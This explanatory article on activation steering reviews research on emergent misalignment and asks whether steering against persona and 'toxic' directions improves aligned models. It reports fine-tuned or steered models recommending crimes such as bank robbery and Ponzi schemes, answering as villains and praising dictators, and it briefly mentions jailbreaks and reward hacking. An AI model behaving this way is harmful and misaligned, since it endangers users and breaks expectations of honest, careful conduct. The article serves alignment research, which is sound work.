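# Symmetry of steering along persona and misalignment directions in language models

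## Steering, persona directions and the question of symmetry

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without changing the prompt or the trained weights. Usually a researcher picks a direction associated with some trait, such as honesty or cruelty, and adds a multiple of it to the model's internal state. A positive multiple pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative one pushes it away. In 2025 and 2026 several groups found directions that make a well-behaved chat model broadly malicious. These findings raise the question of whether steering the opposite way makes a model better than it normally is or only undoes damage.

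### The residual stream and the steering equation

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a long list of numbers. Nearly all current models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in, instead of replacing what was there. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write the update for one layer, with a normalisation step left out, as

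$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \mathrm{MHA}(h_\ell), \qquad h_{\ell+1} = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}(h'_\ell).$$

MHA is the attention step, which moves information between tokens, and MLP is a step that processes each token separately. The running total $h$ is the residual stream, and its values are the activations that steering changes. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the open-weight chat model that Nadaf (2026) studied in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, has 48 layers and represents each token with 5,120 numbers. One token's activation is therefore a point in a 5,120-dimensional space, and a direction is an arrow in that space.

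Steering adds one term at a chosen layer:

$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Some experimenters apply the change at every token, and others only at the tokens the model generates. The later layers then use the altered value as input.

A raw value of $\alpha$ means little because activation sizes differ widely between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) reports average activation lengths, at the steered layers, of about 1,577 in a small Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. A push of 10 units is therefore substantial in the Llama model but trivial in the Qwen model. For this reason, many experiments set the strength relative to the typical activation length. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, for instance, fixes it at 0.4 times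 the median.

Steering with $-\alpha$ moves the activation exactly as far as steering with $\alpha$, in the opposite direction. The effects on behaviour need not be symmetric, because the downstream layers are nonlinear. When Izawa and colleagues steered two ordinary chat models both ways along six persona directions, the text's readability declined sooner and more steeply when they amplified the trait than when they suppressed it.

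### Contrastive vectors

The most common way to get $v$ is to subtract one average from another. Collect responses that show a trait and responses that do not, average the activations over the tokens of each response, and take

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{trait}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no trait}).$$

When the trait is one of character, researchers call the resulting vector a persona vector, a term from Chen and colleagues (2025). Later papers reuse their method with small changes. The method starts with five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair induces the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under all ten prompts, giving 200 responses. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) then have a second model score each response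 for the trait and for coherence, and they discard those that fall short on either. In their running example, the question is what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet, and the "evil" answer is to keep the cash and return the wallet empty.

The recipe generalizes well. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in two open-weight models. It failed completely for "evil" in one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, because the model refused to write the evil examples, which left nothing to average. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted working persona vectors from a model that had completed only 0.22% of its pretraining, the long first phase of training on general text. Vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. At least for the traits they tried, the direction exists well before the model is trained as an assistant.

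A difference of averages includes everything that differs between the two sets, whether intended or not. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) builds a misalignment direction from 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned answers, and cautions that the vector may also encode the answers' content or style. Nadaf avoided part of this problem by having the model process the same response twice, once after a system prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the response tokens were identical, the difference in their activations must come from how the prompt described the speaker.

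The set that gets subtracted matters most for the question of symmetry. Suppose an "evil" vector $v$ is the average activation over villainous answers minus the average over ordinary helpful ones. Then $-v$ points from villainous to ordinary. Neither average includes responses that were better than ordinary, so the construction doesn't determine what lies further along $-v$. Steering past ordinary might produce unusual kindness, blandness, or gibberish, and finding out which requires an experiment.

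### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

The other main source of directions is a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that researchers train to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a very large dictionary. The items are latents (many papers say "features"). In the baseline version that *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes, an activation $x$ goes through two steps:

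$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}.$$

The encoder first gives each latent an activation level, stored as an entry of $z$. The decoder then rebuilds the original activation by adding up the latents' directions, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each multiplied by its latent's level. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises large values of $z$, so most latents are at zero on any given token. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025).

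Researchers name a latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and steer with it by using its decoder direction as $v$ in the steering equation.

ReLU replaces every negative number with zero, so a latent's activation level never goes below zero. A latent for sarcasm can register some sarcasm or none, but not the opposite of sarcasm. Steering strength can be negative, so a researcher can subtract a latent's direction from an activation even when the latent's level is already zero. This changes the activation, but the latent's level stays at zero and doesn't reflect the change.

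Contrastive vectors have no such restriction. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) examined a contrastive vector for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction. Of the latents active on either set of prompts, 51.2% were more active on the set being subtracted. Much of the vector's effect is therefore to reduce latent activations, but an autoencoder applied directly to the vector assigns those latents a value of zero, which makes them look irrelevant.

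A latent's name is also a less reliable guide to the effects of steering than it appears. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen added increasing amounts of a latent whose top texts were "as an AI" disclaimers, and the disclaimers fell from 87.5% of responses to none at the highest strength. At an intermediate strength, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those samples were fully coherent. The label described when the latent was active but did not predict the effect of increasing it. There is even less reason to expect that decreasing a latent will produce the opposite of its label.

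### Subtracting a direction and ablating it

Two different operations both go by the loose description "removing" a direction. Subtraction is the steering equation with a negative strength: every activation moves by the same fixed amount. Ablation, also called projecting out, deletes whatever component the activation has along the direction and touches nothing else. For a $v$ of length 1,

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

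If a two-dimensional activation space has a bad direction $v = (1, 0)$, the first coordinate of an activation measures how much of $v$ it contains.

| Activation before | After ablating $v$ | After subtracting $2v$ | After subtracting $5v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), from a misaligned model | (0, 4) | (1, 4) | (−2, 4) |
| (0.5, 4), from an aligned model | (0, 4) | (−1.5, 4) | (−4.5, 4) |
| (−1, 4), already on the far side | (0, 4) | (−3, 4) | (−6, 4) |

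Ablation sets the activation's component along a direction to zero, so repeating it has no further effect. It barely changes the aligned model's activation, and in the last row it moves the activation toward the bad direction. Subtraction has no stopping point, so only subtraction can move a model well past its starting point. An experiment that ablates a misalignment direction and finds no improvement in an aligned model has therefore not tested steering in the opposite direction.

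Zero is not a natural neutral point in a real model, either. Mayne and colleagues found that in Google's Gemma 2 2B, activations on random text are strongly negative, on average, along the direction of one autoencoder latent. The autoencoder corrects for this with a large constant that keeps the latent near zero. Ablating such a direction would set the activation's component along it to zero, a value the model rarely produces.

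Nadaf tested both removing and adding a small persona subspace (a handful of directions taken together) extracted from an ordinary model. Projecting it out throughout training on bad data cut the resulting misalignment from 27.7% of responses to none, although the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the data. Adding the subspace to the untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of responses. These results are good evidence that the subspace has a causal role in misalignment. The two tests are not symmetric, though, because the subspace was removed during training but added during use.

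### Emergent misalignment

Most of the bad directions in this literature come from work on emergent misalignment, which is broadly malicious behaviour that appears after fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a small set of examples) on narrow bad data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model went on to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked questions unrelated to programming. According to Nadaf, it gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. When Betley and colleagues presented the same vulnerable code as material for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the intent implied by the data matters more than the code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by fine-tuning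 on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. In an example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a model fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

### Four experiments behind one question

"Does steering work in both directions?" can refer to at least four experiments, which differ in the model they start from and what they do to it.

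| Experiment | Starting model | Intervention | What a success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Aligned | Add a bad direction | The direction can cause misalignment |
| Re-alignment | Misaligned | Subtract the bad direction | The misalignment depends on the direction |
| Bad direction subtracted | Aligned | Subtract the bad direction | Less of the bad trait than normal is better than normal |
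| Good direction added | Aligned | Add a good direction | More of a good trait than normal is better than normal |

Studies that induce misalignment by steering usually also test whether steering can reverse it. Wang and colleagues made the original GPT-4o misaligned by adding a "toxic persona" latent, and made misaligned fine-tunes of GPT-4o less misaligned by subtracting it. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, ran the same pair of tests on four open-weight models and reported that steering single features "controls EM in both directions". OpenAI told a general audience that changing the latent's activity can make a model "more or less aligned". These experiments induced misalignment and reduced it in different models, so both descriptions, though fair, are easy to misread as being about steering a single model both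 ways.

Re-aligning a misaligned model doesn't show that steering can improve an aligned one. Suppose fine-tuning on bad data only adds some amount $\delta$ of the bad direction $v$, so that $h_{\text{mis}} = h_0 + \delta v$, where $h_0$ is the original model's activation. Subtracting $\delta v$ then just restores $h_0$. Only a larger subtraction moves past the original model, and the excess is equivalent to subtracting the direction from the aligned model. Real fine-tuning changes more than one direction, so the cancellation is never exact, but the same reasoning applies. It also applies to good directions, such as the helpful-assistant latents that OpenAI added to re-align misaligned versions of GPT-4o.

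Only the last two rows of the table test for above-baseline gains, meaning behaviour better than that of the unsteered, normally aligned model. Steering can produce such gains. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) raised an ordinary Llama model's score on an honesty benchmark by nearly 28 points by steering only the tokens on the dishonest side of a threshold.

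Adding a direction for a wanted trait and subtracting one for an unwanted trait can be the same experiment, depending on how the directions were obtained. If they are contrastive vectors, honest minus dishonest is the exact negative of dishonest minus honest, so adding the honesty vector is the same as subtracting the dishonesty vector. But a toxic latent and a helpful-assistant latent in an autoencoder are separate dictionary entries with their own directions, so reducing one does not necessarily increase the other.

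Failing to find a gain is harder to interpret than finding one, because the test may leave no room for improvement. The aligned fine-tunes that Vetter and colleagues built as controls gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time, so steering could not have improved them by even half a percentage point on that measure.

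## How symmetry is measured, and how a ceiling can hide it

A well-behaved chat model's misalignment rate is already near zero, so steering toward misalignment will nearly always look stronger on that measure than steering away from it, even when both have equally large effects inside the model.

### Equal pushes, unequal percentages

Suppose a model gives a misaligned answer with probability $p$. The odds of a misaligned answer are $p/(1-p)$, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds have no upper or lower limit. In the simplest account of steering, log-odds change in a straight line with steering strength:

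$$\ln\frac{p(\alpha)}{1-p(\alpha)} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + a\alpha.$$

Here $p_0$ is the unsteered rate and $a$ is how strongly the direction acts. The model is symmetric by construction because $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ move the log-odds equally far. The straight line in log-odds becomes an S-shaped logistic curve in probability, steepest at 50% and nearly flat close to 0% and 100%.

A misalignment rate of 1% corresponds to log-odds of about −4.6. Adding 4 gives −0.6, which is a rate of 35.5%. Subtracting 4 gives −8.6, which is about 0.02%. The same two pushes look quite different from other starting points:

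| Unsteered rate | After +4 in log-odds | After −4 in log-odds | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 35.5% | 0.02% | +34.5 and −0.98 |
| 10% | 85.8% | 0.2% | +75.8 and −9.8 |
| 50% | 98.2% | 1.8% | +48.2 and −48.2 |

In the first row, the upward push looks 35 times as strong as the downward one when measured in percentage points. Dividing each change by its headroom makes the downward push look almost three times as strong instead, because it used 98% of the one point available to it, while the upward push used 35% of its 99 points. The two pushes are equal only when measured in log-odds.

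This result follows from the example's assumption that steering works in log-odds. There is fairly good evidence that real steering also works this way at moderate strengths. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say various statements typical of a given persona, such as a psychopathic one. They steered the model in both directions and read the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" directly from its output. The probability of the persona's answer followed a logistic curve for strengths between −3 and 3 on the darker personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 on two nihilistic ones. The pattern broke down at much larger strengths.

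They explain this by supposing that the model detects a concept as a logistic classifier would, by taking the dot product of its activation with a direction $d$. Adding $\alpha d$ to the activation then adds $\alpha\lVert d\rVert^2$ to the log-odds, so the probability is an S-shaped function of $\alpha$. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) derived an S-shaped curve for a simplified transformer by a different route, and found a mostly S-shaped response when they steered real models toward concepts such as evil and joy.

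Neither group measured the usual misalignment rate, which is an average over many questions. An average of logistic curves with different starting points is not exactly logistic, so log-odds are a sensible default for comparing the two directions, but not an exact rule.

### Normalised asymmetry

A ready-made measure of asymmetry comes from work on prompts. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, gave models a choice between two options, A and B, under three conditions: with no extra cue, with a sentence favouring A, and with a matching sentence favouring B. They define steerability toward A, written $s(A)$, as the rise in the log-odds of choosing A when the cue favours A, and $s(B)$ likewise. The normalised asymmetry is

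$$\text{N-Asym}(A,B) = \frac{s(B)-s(A)}{|s(A)|+|s(B)|+0.01}.$$

The 0.01 prevents division by nearly zero. A result of 0 means the model moves equally easily in both directions, and positive values mean it moves more easily toward B.

In their worked example, a model chooses between saving young people (A) and old people (B). With no cue, it picks the young 60% of the time. A cue favouring the young raises this to 80%, while a cue favouring the old raises the rate of picking the old from 40% to 45%. Steerability toward the young is $\ln(0.80/0.20) - \ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.98$, and toward the old it is $\ln(0.45/0.55) - \ln(0.40/0.60) \approx 0.20$. The normalised asymmetry is $(0.20-0.98)/(0.98+0.20+0.01) \approx -0.66$, so this model is much easier to push toward the young than you would expect from its mild 60/40 preference.

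The formula doesn't depend on prompts, so it also applies to activation steering. If A is a misaligned answer and B an aligned one, the logistic example scores 0 from every starting rate. But the score doesn't show how large the effects are. Steerabilities of 0.02 and 0.10 are both trivial, yet they produce an asymmetry of 0.62. A score near 1 or −1 can mean that one push did nothing or that it backfired, so reports should give both steerabilities alongside the score.

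Log-odds also can't correct for having too few samples. With 100 sampled answers per condition, the 1% model would typically give 1 misaligned answer without steering, 36 after the upward push and 0 after the downward push. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so Blandfort and colleagues add half a count to each outcome, a standard correction. The measured shifts are then +3.6 and −1.1, which gives this perfectly symmetric model an asymmetry score of −0.53. With 10,000 answers per condition, the measured downward shift would be about −3.7, close to the true value.

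Starting near 50% avoids ceiling and floor effects, and some asymmetries still appear. Blandfort and colleagues examined conditions in which models had no detectable preference without a cue. They found significant asymmetry in 44.4% of these conditions on their life-saving choices and in 39.3% on a benchmark of social bias. A ceiling or floor can't explain those cases, so unequal responses to opposite pushes are sometimes real, at least when the pushes are sentences in a prompt.

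### A ceiling in a real experiment

Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, encountered a ceiling while studying peer pressure between models. A model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary in which its peers disagreed, and answered again. Hu steered along a direction associated with the model being correct, to test whether this could prevent the model from abandoning correct answers without also preventing it from fixing wrong ones.

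On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, positive steering at a strength of 1 or more raised Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy to 100% in both arms of the comparison. With both arms at the maximum, the experiment could not show whether steering affected them differently, and Hu declined to interpret the result. On ARC, a set of science exam questions, the same model's accuracy stayed near 80% at strengths between −1 and 1, which left room to detect a difference. The changes in the two revision rates never differed by more than about 7 points there.

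In Hu's data on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, a ceiling accounts for much of the asymmetry but not all of it. Before steering, the model already gave up about 96% of its correct answers under peer pressure. Steering at −4 raised that share by 1.7 points, and steering at +4 lowered it by 63.1 points, 37 times as much. In log-odds the two shifts are roughly 0.6 and 3.9, which reduces the ratio to about 6 or 7.

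### Graders that count only bad answers

The usual test for emergent misalignment has a floor, so it can miss improvements in alignment. A second language model, the judge, scores each response from 0 to 100 for alignment and, separately, for coherence. Under the standard rule, set out in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a response is misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. An evasive answer that scores 40 for alignment and an exceptionally thoughtful one that scores 100 therefore both count as not misaligned. If steering raised every answer from 70 to 95, the misalignment rate would stay at zero.

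This seriously limits the detection of gains above baseline, and it applies to the GPT-4o experiments of Wang and colleagues, whose grader also counts misaligned answers. Averaging the raw alignment scores would be better, but an ordinary polite reply may already score close to 100. A fair test needs a scale on which the unsteered model scores well below the maximum, as on the honesty benchmark where Herbster and colleagues had room for a gain of nearly 28 points.

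Even among bad answers, the cut-off affects how much improvement appears. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applies five different cut-offs to the same scored answers. Misalignment fell over training by an average of 1.6 percentage points with the cut-off at 20 and 6.7 points with it at 40. At every cut-off, at least 96% of training runs showed a fall, so the direction of the effect is consistent, but its size depends mostly on the cut-off.

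### Damage to the text

Strong steering in either direction eventually ruins the writing. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this with cross-entropy, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. They proved that in their simplified model, the increase is proportional to $\alpha^2$ when the steering strength $\alpha$ is small. The increase has no linear term because a fully trained model is already at the minimum of its loss, so a small step either way makes it worse by the same amount. In all the real models they tested, cross-entropy formed a U shape around $\alpha = 0$.

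At very large strengths, the added vector overwhelms the rest of the activation, and the output stops depending on the prompt. The U need not be symmetric away from zero, which is consistent with the finding by Izawa and colleagues that amplifying a trait degrades the text at lower strengths than suppressing it does.

Stronger steering doesn't always produce more of the trait. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) built contrastive vectors for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, from pirate personas and double spacing to deception and power-seeking. They steered with strengths from 1 to 20, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers. Trait scores rose at first, peaked at low to moderate strengths and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell steadily throughout. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompting alone. The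 steering average includes some very high strengths, so it doesn't show what a well-chosen strength can achieve. Bas and Novak used only positive strengths, so their results also don't show where the effect peaks when steering away from a trait.

Comparing two directions at a single strength is risky when the effect follows an inverted U, because one direction may be past its peak while the other is still climbing. Pinto (2026, *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*) found a related problem when comparing steering in ordinary chat with steering in agents, which use tools over several turns. In all five model-and-task combinations in the main audit, the effect was larger in the agent at some strengths and larger in chat at others, so a test at a single strength could have given either result.

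Pinto recommends measuring the whole dose-response curve and comparing midpoints, but incoherent output can distort the midpoints too. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's response rose to 99.5% at a strength of 30, then fell to roughly zero at 43 as the model's output became incoherent. A curve fitted through this drop gave the largest positive shift in the study, but measuring where the response first crossed the halfway mark gave a negative shift. Pinto excluded the result.

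Incoherent output can also make a model seem less misaligned. Under the standard rule, an incoherent answer never counts as misaligned. If the misalignment rate is a share of all responses, steering that garbles half of them at random will halve the rate without improving the model's behaviour. Experimenters therefore set a coherence limit, the largest share of incoherent output they will tolerate when choosing a steering strength. Taimeskhanov and colleagues similarly propose ruling out strengths at which the model has clearly degenerated, then picking the one with the strongest effect that stays within a set limit on quality loss.

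If steering in each direction goes only as far as the text stays coherent, say to +3 on one side and −6 on the other, the experiment compares the best achievable result in each direction rather than the effects of equal steering strengths. That is probably the better comparison for practical use, but equal strengths are easier to interpret as evidence about how the model represents alignment.

Random directions are a further control, since any large enough disturbance might change a model's behaviour. Pinto used at least five random vectors per combination, each the same length as the real one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) made its random vectors by shuffling the labels on the training examples before taking the difference of averages. The resulting vector comes from the same data but has no systematic connection to the concept.

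Their evaluation covered 23 steering methods and baselines on two Gemma 2 models. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Weak steering sometimes improved scores on abilities it wasn't meant to affect, but steering in the opposite direction removed those gains or turned them into losses. The improvements must have depended on the direction, because a general benefit from mild disturbance would have appeared in both directions.

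### Criticism of the standard evaluation, and a replacement

In *Position*, an essay on standards of evidence in misalignment research, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual measurements are too fragile to support the claims based on them. When they graded the same model outputs with different judges, and changed whether a score exactly on the threshold counted as misaligned, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Grading alone therefore shifted the log-odds by about 1.35, a third of the push in the logistic example. Many studies also use only about 50 questions, some fewer than ten, and some judge prompts contain leading phrases such as "I am worried it might be harmful".

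They also question what the rate measures, since fine-tuning can make a model generally worse, and such a model may give harmful answers without having taken on a malicious persona. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but odd data, 5.88% of coherent responses counted as misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 4.52% after training on toilet humour. Subtracting a misalignment direction from such a model might lower its rate, but it would be a stretch to say this removed an evil persona.

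A group including several of the same researchers later built a benchmark to fix these problems. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours: toxic content, anti-human sentiment, help with weapons of mass destruction, other dangerous content, deception, discrimination, hallucination and sycophancy. The test has 3,202 items and leaves out any that overlap with the subject of the fine-tuning data. Twelve of the thirteen harmful datasets have a matched benign control, a model fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers. These controls showed almost no increase in misalignment, so the test prompts alone don't produce the effect.

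Across 104 fine-tuned models, the old single rate tracked the overall amount of misalignment well but was a poor guide to its kind. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the usual eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on those eight questions, even though discrimination rose by 0.18. A steering experiment could therefore show full re-alignment on the old measure and still leave a good deal of misbehaviour in place.

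The benchmark scores each behaviour as a change relative to headroom. If $r$ is the rate before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate after, the score is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}.$$

The denominator is how much worse the model could have become, which suits a test of harm but not a test of improvement. For example, eliminating a behaviour that began at 1% scores only −0.01. A study of above-baseline gains should divide by $r$ instead, or use log-odds. It should also check the refusal rate, which the benchmark reports separately, because four of the eight scores count a refusal as aligned behaviour. A model steered to refuse everything would appear to improve on those four.

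The separate scores show room for improvement that the single rate hides. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the models already behaved deceptively on 46% to 70% of the deception items. Domingues and colleagues studied fine-tuning rather than steering, but these figures show that an ordinary model's score on those items could move a long way in either direction.

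## The toxic persona latent in GPT-4o

The best-known case of steering that works "in both directions" is the toxic persona latent that Wang and colleagues reported in June 2025. Their experiments are good evidence that the latent helps cause misalignment, but the ordinary GPT-4o already scores too well on the main test for it to show an improvement.

### How they found it

Wang and colleagues began their search by having GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. For a question about nosebleeds after the sauna, the obviously wrong answer recommends more sauna, while the subtly wrong one recommends taking low-dose aspirin beforehand to thin the blood. They trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each set of answers, and one more copy on insecure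 code.

They tested the copies on 44 open-ended prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. A grader model rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how evil it was, and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as misaligned. If an answer was garbled, off-topic, satirical or a refusal, they generated another. The misalignment rate is therefore the share of usable answers that were misaligned, so garbled text can't lower it by counting as harmless. Copies trained on bad advice about maths, science, health or cars scored between 56% and 71%. The insecure-code copy scored 20%, and the original GPT-4o scored 0%.

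To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the middle layer. They had trained the autoencoder on the base model (GPT-4o before any chat training) because they suspected that the relevant representations form during pretraining. At most 64 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million latents can be active on any one token.

In this comparison, which they call model diffing, they averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of the 44 test prompts in the original model and in a fine-tuned one, then took the difference. They ranked the latents by their average rise across nine misaligned models: the eight trained on obviously wrong advice and the one trained on insecure code. A latent's number is its rank, so latent #10 had the tenth-largest rise.

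A latent's activation can rise without causing misalignment, so the researchers used steering to test which latents had a causal effect. They added each of the top 1,000 latents to the original GPT-4o at a strength of 0.4, relative to the typical activation length. They kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment and tried each at 15 strengths from 0.05 to 0.75. For each latent, they chose the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. They then kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment under that limit, with latent #10 ranked first.

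Wang and colleagues used the same 44 prompts to rank, select and score the latents, so the selected latents' scores are probably slightly inflated, but luck in selection is very unlikely to explain effects this large. When they repeated the ranking with examples from the training data instead of the test prompts, the four strongest latents still came in the top 100.

How the latents were selected matters more for the question of symmetry. Latents made the final list if their activation rose in misaligned models and adding them made the original model worse. The procedure did not favour latents that would make the original model better when subtracted. OpenAI later described other latents whose activation fell during the same fine-tuning, including several for advice and explanations.

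### Why latent #10 looks like a persona

In ordinary web text, latent #10 is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In one passage, two German airmen laugh about the towns they attacked in the Second World War. In chat logs, the latent is most active on offensive passages and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules.

Many jailbreaks ask the model to play a character who has no rules, while others use a cover story such as historical research. Wang and colleagues tested the latent on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 ordinary ones, and found that it responds more to the character than to the rule-breaking. A randomly chosen persona jailbreak produced a higher peak activation than a randomly chosen ordinary prompt 96% of the time, and a higher one than another type of jailbreak 93% of the time.

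The steering results were similar. Adding the latent made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain. When offered one wish, for example, it chose unlimited control over everyone's lives. This also suggests why narrow training has such broad effects. If fine-tuning on bad car advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, it also strengthens that character's other habits.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues shows why fine-tuning would strengthen the latent. They added it to the original GPT-4o and measured how well the model predicted each training dataset. Prediction improved on all the bad-advice datasets and got worse on almost all the good-advice ones. Training can therefore reduce the model's error on bad advice directly by activating the latent, even if nothing else in the model changes.

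The evidence that the latent represents a persona is fairly strong, but all of it concerns the latent at high activation, so it doesn't show what lies in the opposite direction.

### What the sarcasm latents add

Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm. Latent #89 is most active on long passages of sarcastically bad advice, #31 on satire and reported sarcasm, and #55 on sarcastic remarks by fictional characters. Their directions are more alike than those of random latents, but not duplicates. Wang and colleagues compared their effects on a wider set of 179 prompts covering different kinds of misbehaviour. The first row below gives the score on the original 44 prompts, and all figures are percentages.

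| Behaviour | #10 toxic persona | #89 sarcastic advice | #31 sarcasm and satire | #55 sarcasm in fiction | Eight bad-advice models | Original GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment | 57 | 43 | 38 | 23 | 56–71 | 0 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 76 | 43 | 78 | 83–96 | 0 |
| Invented facts | 16 | 38 | 81 | 71 | 98–100 | 0 |
| Factually wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 22 | 18 | 61–92 | 0 |
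| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 18 | 39 | 59 | 0–14 | 1 |
| Pretending to use tools | 6 | 12 | 33 | 35 | 57–81 | 12 |

Adding the toxic persona latent makes GPT-4o recommend crimes but not get facts wrong. The same is true of #89, the sarcastic-advice latent, while #31 and #55 increase both crime recommendations and factual errors. None of the ten latents reproduces the behaviour of a fine-tuned model, which gives wrong answers far more often than GPT-4o does when any single latent is added. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice tends to activate #31 and #55, while fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice tends to activate #249, a latent for understatement.

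So bad-advice training moves the model along several directions at once, and subtracting latent #10 can cancel only part of that movement. The direction also isn't a general scale from bad to good behaviour. In the last row, adding the toxic persona halved the rate at which GPT-4o pretended to use tools it didn't have. The drop was only six points, but the rate should have risen if the direction were such a scale.

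### Steering toward and away from the toxic persona

When Wang and colleagues added latent #10 to the original GPT-4o, misalignment rose from 0% to 57% as they increased the steering strength. The plotted curve stops at a strength of about 0.45 because stronger steering exceeded the limit on incoherent output. At that point, the steered model's overall misalignment score was roughly the same as that of the copies fine-tuned on bad advice.

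OpenAI's researchers also subtracted the toxic persona latent from the nine misaligned models, again using the largest steering strength that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. The longest of these curves extends to about −0.55. Misalignment fell by different amounts across the models. OpenAI's summary describes the suppression as almost complete in the insecure-code model and incomplete in the model trained on bad legal advice. Each of the other nine latents on the shortlist could also reduce misalignment when subtracted. This is good evidence that they play a causal role, because they were shortlisted for their effect in the original model.

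Some of the difference between the insecure-code and legal-advice models may come from their rates of misaligned answers before steering. Suppose steering lowers the log-odds of a misaligned answer by 4 in each model. A rate of 20%, like the insecure-code model's, would fall to about 0.5%, while a rate of 60%, typical of the bad-advice models, would fall only to 2.7%. The bad-advice models also misbehave in a wider range of ways, which suggests that their misalignment may involve more directions that latent #10 doesn't cover.

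Steering also has side effects that the misalignment rate doesn't measure. OpenAI noted that responses sometimes became incoherent or ended abruptly at the strengths needed to cause misalignment, and called adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" compared with fine-tuning. The resampling rule could also hide frequent refusals, because a negatively steered model would be graded only on the questions it answered.

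*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) argues that training on insecure code strengthens dark characters and also damages the model's ability to represent different characters. In Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, prompts for diverse personas produced activations that varied along fewer directions after insecure-code training than in the original model or a secure-code control. Subtracting a fixed vector might therefore not fully repair a model. It can move activations back toward their old average, but it leaves their spread unchanged at the layer where it is applied, so it doesn't restore the lost variety there.

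### The direction nobody steered

In the main experiments, Wang and colleagues did not subtract latent #10 from the original GPT-4o. In the appendices on reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and on how steering affects prediction, they also steered the original model only toward the latents. The steering-methods appendix describes negative steering only for misaligned models. OpenAI researchers kept this design in a later study, steering a misaligned model negatively and a separate, well-behaved model positively. They found many latents that worked in one direction or the other.

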